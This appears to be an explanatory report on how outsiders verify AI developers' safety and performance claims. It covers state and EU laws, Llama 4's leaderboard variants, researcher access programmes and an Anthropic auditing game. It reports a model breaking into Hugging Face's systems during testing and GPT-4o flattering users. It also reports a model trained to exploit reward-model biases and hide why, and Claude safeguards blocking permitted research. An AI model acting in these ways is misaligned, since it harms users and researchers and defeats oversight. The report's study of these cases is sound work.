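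The dispute is partly about what OpenAI promised, and here publication worked well. Within days of the release, outsiders compared the company's plan with its system card and found a specific discrepancy. The Midas Project has a point that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before releasing the model. The dispute is also about what GPT-5.3-Codex can do. Neither the Midas Project nor a regulator could settle that from the system card, because OpenAI's evidence consisted of its own tests and its own experts' opinions.

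### An incident that the law did not cover

The Hugging Face break-in was more serious. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August 2026. On September 29, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department is also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies comply with California law. Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta's team is "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

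SB 53 may be of limited use in this investigation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. Under the law, breaking into another company's systems counts as a critical safety incident only if it hurts someone, causes catastrophic damage, or involves a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attorney general could still try to show that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation.

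*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, concludes that California needs to ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and recommends a stronger system for evaluating models. By early December 2026, Attorney General Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks more closely (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

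### Illinois adds an auditor

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law follows California's, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The law firm Cooley described the audits as a move away from relying only on companies' own documents (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

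Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

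The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also gets the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees what was redacted.

An audit like this could have answered the first half of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute with much better evidence, because the auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had installed the disputed safeguards and how it had interpreted the framework before anyone complained. The second half would be harder to answer, because the law entitles the auditor to "materials" and does not mention testing the model. The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report incidents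 is in another section, so an auditor would examine it only as far as the company's framework deals with incidents.

None of this will produce a public report before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies do a trial audit earlier, to find problems before penalties apply.

### New York adds a regulator

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closer to California's SB 53 than to Illinois's law, although the act has a reputation for being tougher than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

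New York's original act would have let the attorney general see a company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amendments removed that provision. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also does not require outside audits or give the state access to models.

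New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects in their frameworks, while California requires only a description of how they "approach" them. Companies in New York have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The office's power to write rules may turn out to be the most important difference. It can consider new reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, without waiting for another law, but so far there is no guarantee that it will adopt any.

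### The EU adds testing

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". By contrast, companies' own frameworks typically promise outside evaluation only "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible".

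The code exempts a company from using external evaluators if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is sensible because there are few qualified evaluators, but it also gives companies little reason to help increase their number. The code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

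Under the code, the company still selects its evaluators, but Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, to evaluate a model itself. It can do so when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This power is due to begin in August 2026 and, of everything in these laws, comes closest to structured access on terms set by the regulator. California, New York and Illinois have no similar power, though some bills in Congress would give federal evaluators access.

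Even good access to a model would not have revealed everything that went wrong at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators usually test models through an external interface, so they learn little about the developer's own monitoring and security. The Hugging Face incident depended on how OpenAI confined its models, and an evaluator who only sent prompts to one of them could easily have missed the weakness.

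### Can a regulator recognise a false statement?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can argue that it gives companies a reason to be honest. When Google told Fortune in 2025 that it had not broken its commitments, readers could only agree or disagree. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A large developer that makes such a statement risks a lawsuit. In their report, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims.

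California's SB 53 arguably does more for trust than for verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents that the companies wrote, but the law gives it no right to run tests, visit an office or read the internal report behind a summary. If a company falsely claimed that its models ran in a secure sandbox, the office would have no way to detect it.

This objection is strong but not decisive, because someone inside the company usually knows the truth, and the whistleblower rules make it safer for at least some of those people to report it. Once the attorney general's office has a reason for suspicion, it can subpoena emails and test records that no system card contains. The threat of enforcement may deter some companies even if the state rarely acts, although a $1 million penalty is small for a company the size of OpenAI.

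The larger weakness is that a developer can publish a wrong or misleading statement without being dishonest. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI's virology result for o3 was accurate but gave the wrong impression until SecureBio tested the model again. Even a higher fine for dishonesty would not have helped in that case, but the outside testing that the EU requires can correct such impressions.

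### Failures caught and missed

SB 53 has done most to address omitted tests and false claims. It requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a covered model. It also allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, though the accusation remains unproven. When Google published Gemini's model card late, critics could accuse it only of breaking a promise. Companies still decide which tests to run under SB 53, so a company can omit an important test if its framework never promised it.

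The law does not cover false negatives or behaviour that a model hides during tests, except that a company must report some cases of deception if it notices them. A company must publish a new report for a substantially modified model, but nobody checks that it released the version it tested.

The Hugging Face incident was a failure during internal testing. The confidential summaries and incident reports might have brought such a failure to the state's attention, but this one fell outside the definition of a reportable incident. Whistleblowers can already expose poor company practice, and Illinois's audits can do so from 2028. The law mostly doesn't cover harm from everyday use, unless the harm is severe enough to count as a catastrophe.

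## Llama 4's leaderboard score: checking a published claim against the released model

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to a company that exaggerated how good its chatbot is. Outsiders have to check that kind of claim themselves. In April 2025, Meta advertised a leaderboard score for Llama 4 that came from a different version than the one it released, and outsiders checked the claim within days.

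### A score of 1417

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and reported a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each AI model a strength. One AI model's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of their strengths. On the Arena's scale, an AI model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time.

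The score put Maverick second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, researchers then found in the fine print of Meta's documentation that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" in the Arena, which was not the version it had released to the public.

LMArena responded on April 8 with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It published the results of more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles for anyone to review. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about having customised this model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its own policies. It also added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

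By April 12 the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). That rank makes the model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that the gaps between scores were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* uses an index that doesn't depend on Arena votes and places the public version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release, which is respectable but not second best in the world.

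According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it had been experimenting with different versions. Some users had also failed to reproduce Meta's results on other tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, attributed this to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

Meta's claim was literally true. In its launch text, which Willison also quoted, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". But the same sentence promoted Maverick's value for money, so most readers would have assumed that the score belonged to the released model.

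Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in an interview that other outlets reported in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

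### Choosing the best of many variants

The experimental Maverick was probably one of many versions that Meta tried out on the Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models with anonymous names. They traced 27 of these to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which they acknowledge has competing models on the Arena.

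A company that tests many variants can choose to publish only the highest score, which inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1200, but luck in the voting moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. One variant will score 1200 on average. If the company tests two, there are four equally likely outcomes, and in three of them at least one variant scores 1210. The average best score is therefore (3 × 1210 + 1190) / 4 = 1205.

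Testing more variants raises the expected best score further. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten variants will score about 1215 on average, and the best of 27 about 1220, which is a gain of 20 points without any improvement in the models.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score is taking advantage of this noise.

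LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in a simulation. (Their summary gives 100 points for ten variants, which is probably left over from an earlier draft.) LMArena complained that the spread of scores in this simulation was arbitrary, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

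If variants' scores follow a bell curve, a 50-point gain from choosing the best of 20 implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while LMArena's figure implies about five. The smaller standard deviation is plausible if the variants differ only by luck. But real variants also differ in quality, and two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena sees no harm in helping a company find its best model, which is reasonable if the company then releases that model.

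The part of the gain that comes from luck also fades as people keep voting. In the example with 27 variants, doubling the number of votes would bring the winner's score down from 1220 to about 1210. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. They also argued that the system favoured a few large companies, and found no academic lab testing privately. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed.

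New votes would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a version of Maverick they could not download. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so it remains unclear how much of the 1417 score came from selecting among them and how much from tuning the model for conversation.

### Testing which model an interface serves

Meta's fine print disclosed the experimental version, but often there is no such disclosure. Most people use models through an interface and cannot see what is running behind it. A cloud company that offers Llama might quantize the model (store its weights less precisely) to save money, or it might set the model up incorrectly. Al-Dahle's explanation about cloud services was therefore plausible, and outsiders already had a way to test such explanations.

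*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each from the interface, then the same number from a reference, such as a copy of Llama running on the auditor's own computer with Meta's published weights.

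The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their characters match. R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, I is the average between two answers from the interface, and B is the average between one of each. The distance between the two sources is R + I − 2B. If both sources run the same model, answers should match across the two sets about as often as within them, and the distance will be close to zero. For example, if R is 30, I is 34 and B is 25, the distance is 14.

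Some distance will arise by chance, because a model gives different answers each time. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the distance and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the recalculated ones, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular provider. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights, including every one from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would affect the output. One was Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded the company.

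These results date from one point in time and are weak evidence about the same providers today. A flagged endpoint was not necessarily worse, since the test detects a difference without identifying its cause. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test misses some changes. In trials on models that Gao and colleagues had altered themselves, it typically caught the change 77% of the time.

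*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. It combines Gao and colleagues' test with a fingerprinting tool that guesses a model's identity from its answers. On maths and science questions, one service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own versions. Even a service that passes may not be serving the real model, according to the study, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

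The method depends on a trustworthy reference. Llama's published weights provide one, but outsiders have nothing similar for GPT-5. They can compare a reseller's GPT-5 with OpenAI's, or OpenAI's interface today with the same interface last month. Neither comparison would show whether OpenAI serves the model it described in its system card.

### Keeping the test questions secret

Outside testers also face the problem that a developer may learn what is on the test. Questions sent through a company's interface reach its servers in readable form. They could then end up in training data, even by accident, and inflate the next model's score.

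Chatbot Arena has a version of this problem even though users write new prompts every day. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Without Arena data, the model beat a small Llama model 23.5% of the time on a test built from Arena prompts. When 70% of its training examples came from the Arena, it won 49.9% of the time but did no better on a general knowledge test. LMArena pointed out that the Arena-style test had only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the improvement might not carry over to human voters.

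An evaluator can keep its questions private by running an open model like Llama on its own computers, but it can't do this with a closed model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced a possible solution. Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, without showing the company their questions or seeing the model's weights.

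The test took place inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware.
2. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check this fingerprint before they send anything.
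3. Google sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can hide sensitive parts of its own, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to whomever they have agreed on, and shuts down.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one test with prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from the reserves of MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for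 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

The pilot did not fully implement the design. Google could not easily remove all of its proprietary code, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators still had to trust Google somewhat. The test used a single graphics chip, while the largest models would need many linked enclaves. Trask and colleagues say that computing costs are no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review take more effort.

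Keeping the evaluator's questions secret also would not have prevented a repeat of the Maverick episode, because a company could still load a specially tuned version of the model. An enclave can show an evaluator which software is running, but the evaluator cannot see the weights or independently confirm that customers get the same ones.

### Why it took both a claim and public access

The Maverick episode exposed two of the eight kinds of failure: a selective claim and a tested model that differed from the released one. Singh and colleagues partly exposed a third, omitted tests, by counting variants whose scores Meta had never published.

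Checking the score required both Meta's published claim and public access to the model. Without the claim, the released model's 32nd place would have been unremarkable, and researchers might not have known there were two versions if Meta hadn't mentioned it in the fine print. Because the weights were public, LMArena could test the released model without Meta's permission or a place in a research programme. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own interface, LMArena could still have tested it, but Meta could have changed the model at any time.

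Arena voters choose the answer they prefer, so their votes were unlikely to uncover a dangerous capability or harm from everyday use. The votes also could not show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because Meta had supplied a different model from the one it released. Outsiders could learn nothing from the leaderboard about failures during training or internal deployment. Evidence of poor company practice came mainly from LeCun, about nine months later, as he was leaving Meta.

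## Research API programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

GPT and Claude can't be downloaded the way Llama 4 can, so researchers have to study them through interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic control. Both companies have programmes that help some researchers with access, but OpenAI's only lowers the price of ordinary access.

### What the programmes offer

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must work at a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where the API is available. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, checks that applicants are genuine and decides whether each proposal fits its priorities for the programme. The credits expire after a year, and researchers who move to another university can't take them with them.

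OpenAI's research credits work on any publicly available model. OpenAI does not mention unreleased versions, helpful-only models or access to model internals on its grants page, and grant holders must follow the same usage policies as paying customers. R&D World described the programme as still running in July 2026. *OpenAI for Startups*, a directory of discounts, reported in September that OpenAI no longer offered it, but this may apply only to startups.

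Anthropic has a programme for researchers who study safety and the effects of AI on society. According to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic has given them access to Claude "in select cases since 2022", which was before the model went on sale.

Both companies also support scientists who want to use AI for research in other fields, rather than to study the models themselves. Anthropic gives free API credits to scientific projects, especially in biology. In July 2026, OpenAI promised free access to ChatGPT's advanced features to 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

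Researchers who need to see inside a model mostly have to use an open one. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service at Northeastern University, hosts open models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for most academics to run themselves. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, for example to read the activations in one layer and set some of them to zero. NDIF runs the experiment on a copy of the model that many users share, and returns the results. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the software. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF can't offer this access to GPT or Claude because it doesn't have their weights.

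### What researchers said they needed

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated which kinds of access matter for which research. They collected 66 AI safety papers, starting with publications from five AI companies and research groups and adding papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded which models the researchers studied and what access they used. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

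Company researchers used their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers. Academics had internal access in only one of 18 papers, and relied on open models alone in ten and on an API alone in five. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on an API alone, but none of the 19 on alignment (making models do what people want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how models work inside) did. The search began with companies' own publications, so it probably overstates how common internal access was, but this doesn't explain why API users worked almost entirely on evaluation.

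Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how models keep track of a word after a user replaces it with a variable such as x. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them for the mechanism.

Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a writer who published an explanation attributing a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had never had this training.

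They proposed that companies build special research APIs. The table compares the needs they identified with OpenAI's programme in 2026.

| Need | Research that depends on it | What OpenAI's programme adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many automated queries | Evaluation | Up to $1,000 of credits; researchers can request higher rate limits |
| Facts about size, training and data | Alignment, interpretability, explaining test results | Nothing |
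| Output probabilities and control over sampling | Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | Nothing beyond the commercial API |
| Old versions that stay available | Replication | No promise to keep them |
| Fine-tuning | Alignment, robustness, some evaluation | Nothing beyond the commercial API |
| Sets of models that differ only in size or training | Alignment, evaluation | Public models only |
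| Activations and weights | Interpretability | Nothing |

Bucknall and Trager left access to a model's internals out of their proposed API because they considered the internals too sensitive, and the methods for studying them too immature, to justify the risk. They wanted to reserve the API's more sensitive features for trusted researchers, chosen by a board independent of the company's own research.

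### Four obstacles for outside researchers

Anyone who tests a model's safeguards has to ask it for things that the company's terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal. The film artist Reid Southen, a co-author, lost access to Midjourney while testing whether its image generator would reproduce film stills. A ban also interrupts a researcher's other work, and fear of a ban can push people towards safer work, such as testing text instead of more provocative images.

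Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the researcher's account. Because a criminal could pose as a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits vouch for people, or that companies at least offer a transparent appeals process.

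None of the seven developers assessed offered researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In January 2026 HackerOne, which helps companies receive reports of security flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. OpenAI's programme lets researchers appeal against a suspension through its help centre, but doesn't protect them from being suspended.

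A second obstacle is that companies withdraw models. In April 2025, OpenAI began removing an update to GPT-4o four days after starting to release it, because the updated model flattered users. That was the right decision, but researchers who wanted to measure the flattery later, or check someone else's measurements, no longer had access to the model. A research API that kept old versions would let researchers study them without exposing the public to them.

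Companies also hide data that researchers could use. Researchers need the probability that the model gave each token, not just the text, to calculate perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a phrase has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

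Developers often hide the chain of thought too, or show customers only a summary. Apollo Research counted how often GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated, but a researcher who sees only final answers may miss such remarks. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a request fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

Finally, the company chooses whom to help. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into its programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. OpenAI says it especially wants to support early-stage researchers and people with limited resources. An applicant refused $1,000 of credits can still buy access, so the company's choice matters much more for models that are not for sale. Access to those can depend on knowing whom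 to ask. A commenter on Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) recalled that outsiders could have got the GPT-4 base model, which had no chatbot training, just by sending a Slack message.

### The developers' case for limits

Companies have good reasons not to give every researcher everything on Bucknall and Trager's list. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the security risks of such access. It draws on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

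Even black-box access lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. A research programme with very generous limits could make distillation easier, though $1,000 of credits would not help much.

Output probabilities can reveal part of a model. Hurel and colleagues cite an attack by Nicholas Carlini and others on a commercial model. It exploits the model's last step, which multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. If there are 1,000 internal numbers and 50,000 tokens, each query produces 50,000 scores, but these are always a mixture of the same 1,000 columns of the matrix. Once an attacker has collected 1,000 sufficiently different sets of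 scores, every further set is a combination of those, which shows that the model's width (the length of the internal list) is 1,000. The attacker can also work out the matrix, apart from a change of coordinates, but not the rest of the model.

Hackers also have reason to steal an evaluator's login, especially if it opens a model without safeguards. In August 2025, hackers stole access tokens for Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. No AI evaluator was involved, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. Their closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. However, Meta had given out copies of the model, which structured access avoids doing.

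Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and queries and test results as the least risky overall. They include fine-tuning in the riskiest group, but companies already sell it to customers, so the ratings are a weak argument for refusing it to researchers.

Most of the remedies are familiar from other areas of computer security. They include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, access limited to the task, and secure enclaves for work on the weights. Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and suggest safe-harbour terms in evaluators' contracts. But if the developer logs and reviews every session, as they also propose, it sees the evaluator's test questions, which Google's double-blind pilot took great care to prevent.

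### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Nardo argues that access for outsiders is becoming more important and harder to get. Employees of an AI company can use its newest models before anyone else, and Nardo expects public models to lag about three to six months behind. Some models may never be released. Safeguards, prices and limits on fine-tuning could widen the gap.

A fixed delay in outsiders' access to new models matters more as progress speeds up. In a forecast that Nardo borrows, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By May 2029 the speedups are 1,700 times and 84 times, so the same delay would leave outsiders about 20 times slower. These numbers are speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders mostly do other kinds of work.

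Nardo expected safeguards to cause few problems, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers. Several then complained in the comments. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy models. Another, at the research group Forethought, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable often blocked work on strategy, even when the task was only to review documents.

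A METR employee commented that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI can do AI research, but said METR had not stated publicly what access it had. Some commenters defended this silence, arguing that companies might be less willing to grant special access if every other group then asked for it. Others objected that evaluators were making the companies' arguments for them. The objection seems stronger, because a company can easily refuse a request.

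The risks that Hurel and colleagues describe do not rule out better access. One commenter suggested that the total risk need not rise much if, say, a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access. Companies will also want more secure fine-tuning tools for their own use as they rely less on trusting their staff.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sometimes the public finds a problem before any researcher does. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please the user is called sycophancy.

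*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. People often approve of agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

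The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That was weak evidence of quality, because a flattering model would do well in such a trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions.

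By Sunday, April 27, public feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions early.

Outsiders had little chance to catch the flattery before the update's release. OpenAI reserved outside testing for potential frontier models and risky new products, and system cards for big launches. It considered this update fairly subtle, so it did not announce the change prominently. Detecting flattery requires only black-box access, so an outside team with a few days and a suitable set of prompts might well have found the problem.

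### What researchers with API access can catch

Researchers with ordinary access are well placed to find dangerous behaviour in released models. Longpre and colleagues list many examples, including cases where safeguards failed in less common languages and where fine-tuning through an API removed a model's safety training. Researchers can also repeat a company's published tests and catch false or selective claims while the model remains available.

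Researchers in these programmes test the models the public uses, which reduces the risk that the tested model differs from the released one. But a company can update a model with little notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so results may soon be out of date. Without helpful-only versions, researchers can also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Small budgets and hidden reasoning make it harder to find rare misbehaviour or notice when a model recognises a test.

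In the GPT-4o episode, users exposed the harm from real use, while outsiders learned about the omitted test and the managers' questionable decision from OpenAI's own account. The Researcher Access Program covers only public models, so researchers could not have used it to discover any of this before release. Nor can they use it to observe failures during training or internal deployment.

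## The hidden-objective experiment and the limits of black-box access

Researchers who use an API see little more than what a model writes. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports an experiment on how much such researchers can miss. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective, gave it to four teams who did not know the objective, and recorded which teams identified it. This kind of exercise is now called an auditing game.

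### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes by giving answers that score well but nobody wants. GPT-4o's flattery probably arose similarly, from a training signal that favoured agreeable answers.

In an extreme case, Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on all but five of these biases and to keep quiet about the reason. The model acted on the remaining five too. This suggests it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models rate highly, and not just the specific biases it was trained to act on.

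In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy of the experiment's model from Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers give an idea of how such a model looks to a user. In a conversation about photosynthesis, it gave the efficiency of some plants as 3.5%, repeated the figure as odds of 1:28, and finished by recommending documentaries. When the user asked why, an early version explained that reward models favour such things. The final version, trained not to reveal this, replied that it found the odds format helpful. A user would probably find these answers slightly strange but not investigate further.

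### Four teams with three days each

Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had only black-box access through an API. After three days, the first three teams had identified the objective and the fourth had not.

The winners combined unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of "features" that ideally each correspond to a recognisable concept. If a feature for chocolate activates in a context unrelated to chocolate, an auditor can investigate why.

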